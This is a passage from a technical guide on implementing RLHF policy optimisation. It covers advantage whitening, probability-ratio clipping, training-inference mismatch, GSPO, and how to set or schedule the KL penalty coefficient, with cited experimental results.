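The division also changes the strength of the KL penalty from prompt to prompt. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss with one $\beta$ for all prompts. Dividing a group's rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation. The standard deviations here are 0.022 and 2.2, so the penalty relative to the raw scores is 100 times weaker for the first prompt. The policy is therefore freest to move away from the reference model on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between responses.

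When responses are scored only as right or wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. If one response in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.5 if four are correct, so the first prompt gets about 1.5 times the weight of the second. A prompt with one correct response in 64 gets about four times the weight of one with half its responses correct. This helps the policy learn from rare successes, but it also increases the effect of a response that reached the right answer by luck.

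Recent experiments suggest that the division can destabilise training when the reward includes a KL penalty. Yao and colleagues' runs collapsed when they subtracted the penalty before GRPO's normalisation. Shah and colleagues trained stably with $k_1$ in the reward, using a leave-one-out baseline without division. The two studies used different models and settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Neither result shows that the division does harm when the penalty is in the loss.

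A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of the update steady without giving nearly identical responses the same weight as very different ones.

Small groups are also more sensitive to how a software library calculates variance. Hugging Face found that TensorFlow's variance function divides by the number of values, $n$, while PyTorch's divides by $n - 1$ by default. The difference is negligible in a batch of thousands of tokens, but in a group of four responses PyTorch's default makes the advantages 13 per cent smaller.

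### Batches with almost no spread

If every value in a batch or group is identical, the standard deviation is zero and whitening divides zero by zero. The resulting "not a number" value can spread through the gradient to the whole model. Lambert lists GRPO groups with identical rewards among the common silent bugs. Such groups occur often when a program marks answers right or wrong, since the policy may get all its attempts at a problem right or all wrong.

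Code usually prevents this by adding a small constant to the divisor, but the size and position of the constant matter:

| Code | Constant | Smallest possible divisor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's whitening function | $10^{-8}$, added to the variance | $10^{-4}$ |
| Lambert's advantage whitening | $10^{-8}$, added to the standard deviation | $10^{-8}$ |
| Lambert's GRPO advantages | $10^{-4}$, added to the standard deviation | $10^{-4}$ |

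With any of these constants, identical values in principle give advantages of exactly zero, so the group affects the policy only through any KL penalty in the loss. But rounding can make the computed mean of several copies of 0.1 differ from 0.1 by nearly $10^{-8}$. That error could produce an advantage of 0.4 or more with the smallest constant, though the advantage stays below 0.0001 if the divisor is at least $10^{-4}$.

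None of these constants helps when the spread is small but real. If the rewards in a group differ by about 0.001, even the larger constant reduces the advantages by less than about a tenth, and the group still produces a nearly full-sized update. The same can happen across a whole batch late in training, when the critic predicts rewards well. The remaining advantages are then mostly noise, and whitening scales them up to the size of a useful signal.

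Token rewards can also lose most of their variance if every response in a batch fails and scores zero. Only the KL penalties then remain, and whitening scales them up until their standard deviation is 1. This can turn a slight pull towards the reference model into a strong one.

Developers can spot these cases by logging the standard deviation before whitening, because the whitened values always look normal. They can then drop groups whose standard deviation is below a threshold, or use a much larger constant. With right-or-wrong rewards, dropping only the groups with identical rewards loses no information from the score. With a learned reward model, the threshold should reflect the smallest score difference the model can reliably detect.

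## Keeping the probability ratio within bounds

PPO multiplies each token's advantage by a probability ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Whitening keeps the advantages moderate but doesn't affect the ratio. PPO's clipped objective limits the ratio's influence only in some cases, so most implementations add further guards.

### How a ratio explodes

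A token's probability ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its probability at sampling. A token sampled with probability 0.5 can reach a ratio of at most 2, while one sampled with probability 0.001 could reach 1,000. The same increase in log-odds also raises the ratio more for rare tokens. Adding 1 to a token's log-odds multiplies its probability by 2.7 if it started at 0.001, but only by 1.006 if it started at 0.99.

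The probability ratio moves away from 1 because PPO updates the policy repeatedly on one batch. If the code takes a single gradient step per batch, every ratio equals 1 when it computes the gradient, and clipping has no effect. With several minibatches, the policy has already changed before the second one, and each further pass over the batch adds to the change. Lambert gives two to four passes as typical and warns that beyond about six the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the samples. Clipping can remove a token's gradient once its ratio leaves the permitted band, but all tokens share the same weights, so updates for other tokens can push that ratio further out.

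The ratio can also be wrong before any update if the code computes the two probabilities under different conditions, for example with dropout on, at different temperatures or in two different programs.

### The gap in PPO's clipping

PPO's clipped loss is the larger of an unclipped and a clipped term. The table shows both terms for a token whose probability ratio has reached 10, with $\epsilon = 0.2$. The last column gives the number that multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability.

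| Advantage | Unclipped loss | Clipped loss | Loss used | Gradient multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −50 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| −5 | 50 | 6 | 50 | 50 |

Once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, a token with a positive advantage drops out of the update, but the loss for a token with a negative advantage keeps growing with the ratio without limit. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, describe the same asymmetry as a range of token weights, from 0 to $1+\epsilon$ for positive advantages and from $1-\epsilon$ to infinity for negative ones.

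The update is in the right direction but too large. In a minibatch of 1,000 tokens with ratios near 1 and whitened advantages, this one token counts about as much as 60 typical tokens. The resulting step can change the ratios of other tokens in the batch.

The loss multiplies the probability ratio by the advantage, so a large ratio amplifies the effect of an extreme reward. If an extreme score makes a token's advantage ten times larger than usual and the ratio is also 10, the token's weight is 100 times the usual one. Clipping the scores and whitening the advantages therefore also limit the effect of a large ratio.

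### Guards in the update and what they cost

The simplest way to keep the ratio within bounds is to make fewer updates per batch. Training for the same number of steps then requires generating more responses, which is usually the slowest part of training. Hugging Face's summarisation runs made four passes over each batch and took about 7,800 gradient steps on one million responses. With one pass per batch, the same number of steps would require four million responses.

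Dual-clip PPO adds a second clip that caps the loss for negative advantages at $-c\,\hat A_t$, where $c$ is a constant above 1, often 3. With $c = 3$, the loss in the example cannot exceed 15. Above a ratio of 3, the loss no longer depends on the ratio, so the gradient is zero. The drawback is that training on the batch no longer corrects the bad tokens whose probability has risen most.

Lambert describes CISPO, an algorithm without a critic, which clips the ratio and then treats it as a fixed weight on the gradient. The token in the example keeps a gradient multiplier of 6, so the policy still learns to avoid it. But tokens with positive advantages also keep their gradients after their ratios leave the band, so clipping no longer removes the incentive to raise their probabilities further.

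Code can also skip a batch whose ratio passes a threshold. A threshold on the average ratio can miss tokens with extreme ratios, since one token at 1,000 among 25,000 tokens at 1 raises the average only to 1.04. If the threshold applies to the largest ratio instead, thousands of useful tokens can be discarded because of one extreme token. The training library SWIFT offers a narrower rule for GRPO, which is off by default. It drops a response only if the response has diverged past a chosen threshold and has a negative advantage, a case that PPO's clipping does not cover.

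Gradient clipping acts later, on the gradient of the whole minibatch. If the gradient's norm exceeds a limit, the code scales the gradient down to that limit without changing its direction. A token that dominates the gradient therefore still determines the direction of the step, and the other tokens' contributions shrink along with its own. The usual optimiser, Adam, already divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so gradient clipping matters mainly for sudden spikes. Clipping also limits how much a spike inflates Adam's running averages, which would make later steps smaller.

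Value clipping limits the critic's updates and affects the ratio only indirectly, by keeping the next batch's advantages from changing abruptly. Suppose the critic predicted 0.3 when the policy generated the response, the target is 1.5 and the clipping limit is 0.2. Once the prediction passes 0.5, the code calculates the loss as if the prediction were still 0.5. The loss is then constant, so the critic stops learning from that token until the next batch.

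How much value clipping restricts learning depends on the scale of the rewards. Hugging Face's limit of 0.2 was only a tenth to a seventh of the standard deviation of its scores. If reward whitening has multiplied the final reward by 22, as in the earlier 500-token example, the same limit allows almost no learning per batch. This may be one reason why value clipping helps in some studies and not in others.

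### Dropout and temperature

Dropout sets random parts of a network's activations to zero during training. Two passes over the same text then give different probabilities, so the ratios differ from 1 before the first update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Hugging Face disabled dropout for this reason. Disabling it also removes its protection against overfitting, which the KL penalty partly replaces.

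Temperature errors are harder to notice. To sample at temperature 0.7, the code divides the model's raw outputs (logits) by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities, which makes likely tokens even likelier. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.04 at temperature 0.7. If the code omits the division only in the ratio's numerator, the rarer token has a ratio of about 2.4 before any training. If it omits the division only in the denominator, the ratio is about 0.4.

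If the code doesn't divide the logits by the sampling temperature when computing both the old and new log probabilities, the ratio still starts at 1 and looks correct, but the gradient is computed for a different distribution from the one that produced the samples. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that without this division, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

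### Adam's epsilon

Hugging Face's 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's code, which uses PPO with a critic, found that the optimiser alone could make ratios more extreme. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_t$ of its gradient and $v_t$ of its squared gradient. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the averages' decay rates. It also adds a small constant, $\varepsilon$, to avoid dividing by zero. With $\alpha$ as the learning rate and $\hat m_t$ as the corrected average gradient, the two libraries take these steps:

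$$\text{PyTorch: } \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \alpha\,\hat m_t\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}.$$

The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam differ only in the term added to $\sqrt{v_t}$. PyTorch multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the bias correction, which makes it about 32 times smaller on the first step at the usual $\beta_2$ of 0.999. The two terms converge as training continues, and after 1,000 steps PyTorch's is about 80 per cent of TensorFlow's.

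The difference matters for weights with small gradients. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, a weight whose first gradient is $10^{-4}$ moves by 91 per cent of the learning rate in PyTorch and 24 per cent in TensorFlow. With the same settings, PyTorch therefore takes larger steps early in training.

To isolate this effect, Hugging Face saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's original code and trained on them with different optimisers. The table compares measurements from the first two epochs. The last column shows results for Hugging Face's own version of Adam, written to follow TensorFlow's formula.

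| Measurement | Original TensorFlow run | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL divergence was about six times as large and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. The formula is almost certainly the cause, because the TensorFlow-style version nearly reproduced the original numbers. But the comparison covers only the start of one run and doesn't show that the final model was worse.

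In full training runs, the two versions of Adam performed about equally well on gpt2, the smallest GPT-2 model. On gpt2-xl, the largest, PyTorch's version produced much bigger spikes in KL divergence and score, especially on the sentiment task. In one random seed the divergence reached 17.5, which Hugging Face took as a sign of over-optimisation. Hugging Face doesn't explain why the larger model was affected more. The reason may be that individual weights in a larger model have smaller gradients, since the position of $\varepsilon$ matters most when gradients are small.

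A developer who ports a TensorFlow recipe to PyTorch can use the TensorFlow formula or raise the learning rate gradually over the first steps. Raising it gradually is easier to implement, but it slows learning for every weight, including those that $\varepsilon$ barely affects.

### When two programs compute different probabilities

Most large training systems now generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP. Both load the same weights but do the arithmetic in a different order, so rounding makes their results differ. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens with a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. They also found that vLLM did not directly return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling, which adds a gap similar to the temperature error.

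The experiments on this mismatch used REINFORCE or GRPO, neither of which has a critic. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the mismatch makes training collapse. The researchers built VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match FSDP's exactly, and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with REINFORCE. With vLLM, training began to degrade after step 280, and the reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on the validation problems. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 on the training problems and 0.534 on the validation problems. Repeated passes over the same batch cannot explain the collapse, because each batch received only one update.

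PPO and GRPO add a choice of denominator for the ratio. Let $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ be the probability that the generation program assigned to a token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the probability that the training program gives it with the same weights. The full ratio is then

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{gen}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\rho} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}}}_{k},$$

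where $\rho$ measures the change due to training and $k$ the disagreement between the programs. If the training program recomputes the old probabilities, every $\rho$ starts at 1 and the code ignores $k$. If the code uses the probabilities from generation, PPO's clipping acts on the product, so some tokens lie outside the band before training has changed them.

Both choices failed with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while VeXact kept the training reward at about 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With the probabilities from generation, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Recomputation distorted the loss most for tokens with negative advantages.

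In PPO, the mismatch can also enter the KL penalty. If the policy's log-probabilities come from the generation program and the reference model's from the training program, tokens receive a nonzero penalty, positive or negative, even when the two models have identical weights. Computing both sets of log-probabilities in the same program avoids this.

### Capping the mismatch

A common correction clips $\rho$ as usual and multiplies the token's gradient by $k$ to compensate for sampling from the wrong distribution. Since $k$ can be very large, Yao, Liu and colleagues cap it at a fixed value, a method called truncated importance sampling. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the conference version of their work, reports that this stabilised training even when the generation program used heavily compressed weights. The cap introduces bias, because tokens whose $k$ exceeds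 it get less weight than an exact correction would give them.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. If the training program gives a token probability $p$ and the log-odds from the two programs differ by $d$, then

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{d}.$$

A difference of 1 gives $k = 2.5$ for a token with $p = 0.1$ and 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. A fixed cap of 2 would reduce the first token's weight and leave the second unchanged, although the programs differ by the same amount on both. Yu and colleagues therefore cap $k$ at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, which is 3.07 for the first token and 1.02 for the second.

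They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics problems using a GRPO loss. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and a small rounding difference can change which ones, so they are especially prone to mismatch. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three random seeds.

| Treatment of the mismatch | Qwen1.5-MoE (%) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
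|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact $k$ | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap on $k$ | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Drop tokens with $k$ outside an interval | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap that depends on $p$ | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |
| FP16 arithmetic | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |

The cap that depends on $p$ had the highest average on all three models, but its lead over dropping tokens was less than a point, and results varied by a similar amount between seeds. Large values of $k$ cause nearly all the noise, which is a more useful finding for other methods. In one trained model, tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance. When Yu and colleagues also raised the smallest weights, average accuracy on Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 34.8 to 6.0 per cent. It is therefore better to cap large values of $k$ and leave small ones unchanged.

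According to *Defeating the trainer-generator*, Qi and colleagues (2025) traced the mismatch to rounding in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and eliminated it by switching to FP16, which rounds more finely. But the table shows that FP16 hardly improved on no correction in Yu and colleagues' runs. They attribute this to differences between the programs that finer rounding reduces but doesn't remove.

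Correcting the ratio may also only postpone the failure. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that capping or dropping tokens sometimes kept training stable for longer but did not prevent collapse. It attributes the mismatch partly to the size of the updates and therefore recommends a learning-rate schedule. Smaller updates slow learning, but they limit both $\rho$ and $k$.

### Asynchronous training

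Asynchronous systems generate new responses while the policy is still learning from earlier ones. This keeps all the processors busy, but the samples come from a policy that is one or more updates old. If each update adds 0.05 to a token's log-probability, its probability ratio is 1.05 after one update and 2.7 after twenty.

The documentation for the training library verl treats stale samples and software mismatch as the same problem, because in both cases the samples come from a different distribution from the policy being trained. The effect of clipping on these samples depends on which old probabilities are used as the ratio's denominator. If the training program recomputes them with its latest weights, the ratio starts at 1, so clipping limits only the changes made after the batch arrives and doesn't account for how old the samples are. If it uses the probabilities from generation, the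 ratio also includes policy changes made during the delay, and tokens whose ratio already exceeds the upper limit contribute nothing to the update when their advantage is positive.

Shah and colleagues used KL penalties to stabilise critic-free training on stale samples. These penalties limit how far the policy moves in total, and so how far it gets from the older policies that generated the samples.

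### One ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues replace the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole response. Their algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), has no critic and computes advantages as GRPO does. For a response of $T$ tokens, it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \rho_t\right),$$

and clips the whole response when $s$ leaves a narrow band. Averaging makes a single extreme token almost harmless. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, $s$ is 1.0023. With an advantage of −5, the weight on that token's gradient is then about 5, before averaging over tokens, instead of 50.

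The band has to be much narrower than for token ratios. Zheng, Liu and colleagues let $s$ fall by 0.0003 or rise by 0.0004, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in GRPO. The upper limit allows the probability of a whole response to grow by a factor of about 1.5 if the response has 1,000 tokens, and about 55 if it has 10,000.

The researchers compared GRPO and GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, splitting each batch into four minibatches. After each update, about 10 per cent of the sub-networks used for the same response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO converged properly only when the researchers stored the original choice of sub-networks and reused it, which required extra memory and communication. GSPO trained stably without this and reached higher rewards and benchmark scores with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about 100 times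 as many tokens.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that token ratios are unsound because each one relies on a single sampled token and so adds noise instead of correcting the distribution. This is not decisive, since each response is also a single sample. The exact correction for a whole response would also be the product of the token ratios, without the averaging in their measure. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports training a model of the same kind with the response-level clipping but without the response-level weights. The learning curves were nearly unchanged, so the clipping probably provides most of the benefit.

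Response-level clipping also has drawbacks. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when a response crosses the limit, every token in it is discarded, including those whose own ratios are acceptable, while large local changes can average out and avoid clipping. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that sharing one ratio across the response obscures which tokens deserve credit, and that the narrow limits can slow learning.

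Results also vary by model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, GSPO scored higher than the uncorrected run on Qwen3-30B-A3B (69.2 per cent against 68.3) but lower on Qwen1.5-MoE (28.9 per cent against 31.0). *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and Fu, 2025) describes a milder alternative that keeps the token ratios for training and uses the geometric mean only to reject responses with a large software mismatch. This method is available in verl from version 0.6.0.

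PPO with a critic gives each token its own advantage, which fits poorly with a single clipping decision for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues propose a variant, GSPO-token, that keeps the shared ratio but allows a different advantage for each token. A critic could supply those advantages, but their experiments don't include this combination.

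## Setting and changing the KL coefficient

Ratio clipping limits how far a single batch can move the policy. The KL coefficient $\beta$ limits how far the policy gets from the reference model over the whole run. Developers handle it in four main ways:

| Approach | What the developer chooses | What depends on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | $\beta$ | The final KL divergence |
| Adaptive controller | A target KL divergence | $\beta$ |
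| Annealing | A first value, a last value and the curve between them | The KL divergence at each stage |
| No penalty | Nothing | The KL divergence, which only the learning rate and the length of the run hold back |

### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the code adjust $\beta$ after every batch. With $n$ responses in the batch and a setting $H$ called the horizon, the rule in OpenAI's code is

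$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\left(1 + \frac{n}{H}\,e\right), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right).$$

KL here is the divergence from the reference model, summed over each response and averaged over the batch.

Hugging Face lists a starting $\beta$ of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. Suppose a batch of 512 responses has a measured KL of 12, twice the target. The relative error is 1, which the code caps at 0.2, so it multiplies $\beta$ by $1 + 0.2 \times 512/10{,}000 = 1.010$, raising it from 0.150 to 0.152. At about 1 per cent a batch, $\beta$ takes 68 batches to double, or roughly 35,000 responses. The style tasks used batches of 1,024, which double the increase per batch and halve the number of batches needed, so doubling $\beta$ takes the same number of responses.

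Because of the cap, every KL above 7.2 raises $\beta$ by the same 1 per cent, so the controller is nearly useless against a sudden spike. If the KL jumps from 6 to 60 and stays there for five batches, $\beta$ only rises from 0.15 to 0.158. The penalty itself restrains the policy during the spike, since it grows tenfold, from 0.9 to 9 points per response, even with $\beta$ unchanged. In one of Hugging Face's gpt2-xl runs, the KL spiked to 17.5, nearly three times the target.

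Removing the cap would make the controller faster and more erratic. A KL of 12 would then raise $\beta$ by 5 per cent a batch, and a KL of 60 would raise it by 46 per cent, so a few unusual batches could make the penalty several times too strong.

The controller's slow response also matters at the start of training. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its KL is zero and the controller lowers $\beta$ by 1 per cent a batch until the KL passes 4.8. If that takes 50 batches, $\beta$ falls to 0.09. It starts to rise only once the KL exceeds 6, and takes about 50 more batches to return to 0.15, so the policy is likely to overshoot the target. A developer who sees an early overshoot can start from a lower $\beta$ or shorten the horizon.

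The right target also depends on response length, because the target applies to the whole response. A target of 6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) allows an average of 0.25 nats per token over the 24 tokens of a style continuation, but only 0.012 over 500 tokens, which may leave the policy hardly any room to change. If responses grow longer during training, a constant target becomes stricter per token.

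### Distance and price

A target fixes how far the policy travels, and a fixed $\beta$ fixes the price of travelling. If $R(K)$ is the highest average score the policy can reach at a divergence of $K$ nats, the ideal policy for a given $\beta$ sits where

$$\frac{dR}{dK} = \beta.$$

The KL-penalised objective is highest at the point where one more nat of divergence from the reference model would raise the reward by exactly as much as it raises the penalty. Before that point, the policy improves the objective by moving further from the reference model, and beyond it, by moving back.

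Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic give a rough idea of the shape of $R$ in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their runs the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explain this by noting that a small change in the policy changes the score in proportion to its size, but changes the KL in proportion to its square. If $R = a\sqrt{K}$ for some constant $a$, the condition above gives

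$$K = \left(\frac{a}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Halving $\beta$ then quadruples the distance. With $a = 1$, the policy would settle at 25 nats for $\beta = 0.1$ and at 100 nats for $\beta = 0.05$. These figures are only a guide, because PPO approaches the ideal policy slowly and the square-root relation may not hold far from the reference model.

The formula suggests why equal coefficients can lead to unequal distances. Suppose the run with one seed improves a little faster than the run with another, so that $a$ is 1.2 instead of 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the faster run settles at 36 nats and the other at 25. A controller with a target of 25 nats would bring both to that distance, using coefficients of 0.12 and 0.10, and they would score 6 and 5 respectively. Their scores are then easy to compare, because any difference comes from how well each run improved within the same distance.

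A controller also corrects for the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, $a$ doubles, and under a fixed $\beta$ the policy moves four times as far. A controller would instead double $\beta$, which keeps the policy where it was. It also offsets the changes in the penalty's effective strength that running normalisation can cause, though with a delay.

The drawback is that the controller pushes the policy towards the target KL even when the task needs less change. If a task needs only 2 nats and the target is 6, the controller keeps lowering $\beta$, halving it about every 35,000 responses. Over the two million responses that Ziegler and colleagues used, the penalty would nearly vanish, and the policy could use the remaining 4 nats to exploit flaws in the reward model. A fixed coefficient doesn't have this problem, because the policy stops moving when further change would add more to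 the penalty than to the score.

Developers can also compare runs at equal distance without a controller. Wang and colleagues trained with many fixed coefficients and used a rule of thumb to predict where each run would settle. For one mixture of their two rewards, they used nine coefficients from 0.057 to 0.173, spaced closely at the lower end because a small change in $\beta$ there moves the policy a long way. This method needs several runs instead of one, but each run's objective stays the same throughout.

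Ziegler and colleagues used their controller for descriptive writing, with a KL target of 6 nats, and for positive sentiment, with a target of 10. For summarisation they kept $\beta$ fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They did not test whether the controller produced better models than a fixed coefficient.

### Annealing on a preset schedule

KL annealing changes $\beta$ according to the step number, regardless of the measured KL. *Baichuan 2* (2023), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.005 over 350 iterations of PPO training for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat models. The report does not give the shape of the decay or a reason for it.

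The shape matters a great deal when the range is this wide:

| | Straight-line decay | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ halfway through | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Average $\beta$ over the run | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Share of the run with $\beta$ below 0.05 | 23% | 62% |

A developer who copies only the two endpoints could therefore train with half or twice the average penalty that Baichuan used.

There is a reasonable case for starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it later. Early in a run the critic predicts rewards poorly, so the advantages are unreliable, and a strong penalty limits the damage from bad updates. As the policy improves, each further nat of KL raises the score by less. Under the square-root relation, a fixed $\beta$ eventually stops the policy from improving, and lowering it allows progress to continue.

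The evidence for the first of these benefits is weak. Zheng and colleagues compared several penalty weights, and all of their runs fluctuated at the beginning, including those with the strongest penalty. Training the critic before the policy is a more direct remedy, and Baichuan did that too, for 20 steps.

Starting with a low KL coefficient and raising it during training lets the policy make its easy gains quickly, while it is still close to the reference model and the reward model is most reliable. The penalty then grows stronger as the policy begins to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. This helps because over-optimisation tends to appear late in training. A decaying schedule weakens the penalty as that risk grows, so it needs a fixed stopping point or regular checks by people or an independent judge.

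The effect of a schedule for $\beta$ depends on the learning rate. OpenAI's 2019 code lowered the learning rate to zero over the run, so the last values of $\beta$ would have had little effect. Baichuan kept the learning rate constant, so the low final value of $\beta$ had its full effect.

Hardly any controlled evidence separates the effect of a schedule from that of its average coefficient. Baichuan reports no model trained with a constant $\beta$. A run that decays $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.005 may beat one fixed at 0.2 only because 0.2 was too strong. A fair test would also include a run with $\beta$ fixed at the schedule's average and another with a constant $\beta$ tuned to finish at the same KL divergence as the scheduled run. Until someone runs that comparison, a fixed coefficient is the easier starting point, since a developer can tune one number more thoroughly than the three that define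 a schedule.

### Replacing the reference model

A developer can change the reference model used to measure KL instead of lowering $\beta$. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the supervised model is the reference in the first round of training, and the resulting policy is the reference in the second. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does the same, and Lambert also lists an earlier RL checkpoint as a possible reference.

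The formula for the ideal policy shows what a reset does. If the two rounds use reward models $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the same $\beta$, then

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\,r_1/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{\,r_2/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\,(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}.$$

If the reference is reset to the latest policy after each round and the reward model stays the same, $n$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same ideal policy as a single round at $\beta/n$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point reward lead multiplies a response's likelihood relative to the lower-scoring one by about 22,000 after one round and about 485 million after two. Resetting the reference in this way is therefore a form of annealing, because it lowers the effective coefficient while the logged value stays constant.

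Resets make more sense when people supply new comparisons between rounds, because the exponent then adds up scores from different reward models. A response that exploits an error in only one model gains probability once, while a response that all the models rate highly gains it every round. Errors that the models share still accumulate.

The measured KL falls to zero each time the reference model is reset to the current policy, which can hide how far the policy has moved from the original supervised model. Also logging the divergence from that original model shows the total change. If the policy has already learned a bad habit, the new reference model has it too, and the penalty then discourages unlearning it. Bai and colleagues avoided these problems by training a new model in each round instead of continuing with the previous one.

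### Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.05

Published advice conflicts on how strong the KL penalty should be. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001 and thought the penalty probably made very little difference and might be unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and called the penalty critical to stable training, because it let runs continue for many more steps.

Part of the conflict comes from how Zheng and colleagues describe the earlier work. They write that Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, found no significant effect from the KL penalty, but Bai and colleagues estimated the effect without comparing coefficients. The KL in their runs was typically below 100 nats, so with a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty was typically below 0.1 points. On their scale, people prefer a response with a 0.1-point lead 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. Their reasoning is sound for that coefficient,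 but it doesn't show that a stronger penalty would have been useless. With a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for the same 100 nats would have been 5 points.

When Zheng and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, weaker penalties consistently led to higher scores and larger departures from the original policy. With a weight of 0.05, the KL divergence stayed close to zero, yet they judged that the responses had improved considerably. The difference from runs without a penalty was most visible late in training.

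Different score scales alone are unlikely to explain the gap between the two groups' coefficients. Bai and colleagues used raw scores, while the recipe that Zheng and colleagues recommend normalises them. If the 0.05 applied to normalised scores, the two penalties would be equally strong only if Bai and colleagues' scores had a standard deviation of 0.02. Human raters would then be almost equally likely to prefer either of two responses one standard deviation apart, which is implausible for a useful reward model. With a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.9, as in Hugging Face's summarisation study, the penalties would differ by a factor of about 70 to 95, more than the fiftyfold difference between the coefficients. If Zheng and colleagues instead applied the penalty to raw scores, their scores would have to be 50 times as spread out as Bai and colleagues' for the penalties to be equally strong.

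Model size is a more plausible explanation. Zheng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter policy. Bai and colleagues trained policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, found the smaller ones generally harder to stabilise, and stopped some runs early because training had become unstable. They also found that larger reward models withstood optimisation better than smaller ones. Their results with small models are therefore closer to those of Zheng and colleagues than the remark about an unnecessary penalty suggests. However, Bai and colleagues propose a different cause: the reward models had trained almost entirely on text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so text from much smaller policies was unlike their training data.

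The length of training probably contributes too. With $a = 1$ in the square-root formula, the penalty would balance the score at 100 nats for a coefficient of 0.05, but at 250,000 nats for a coefficient of 0.001. No practical run reaches 250,000 nats, so with the smaller coefficient the outcome depends on when the developer stops training. A very small penalty can therefore appear harmless in a short run and still fail to prevent a collapse in a longer one.

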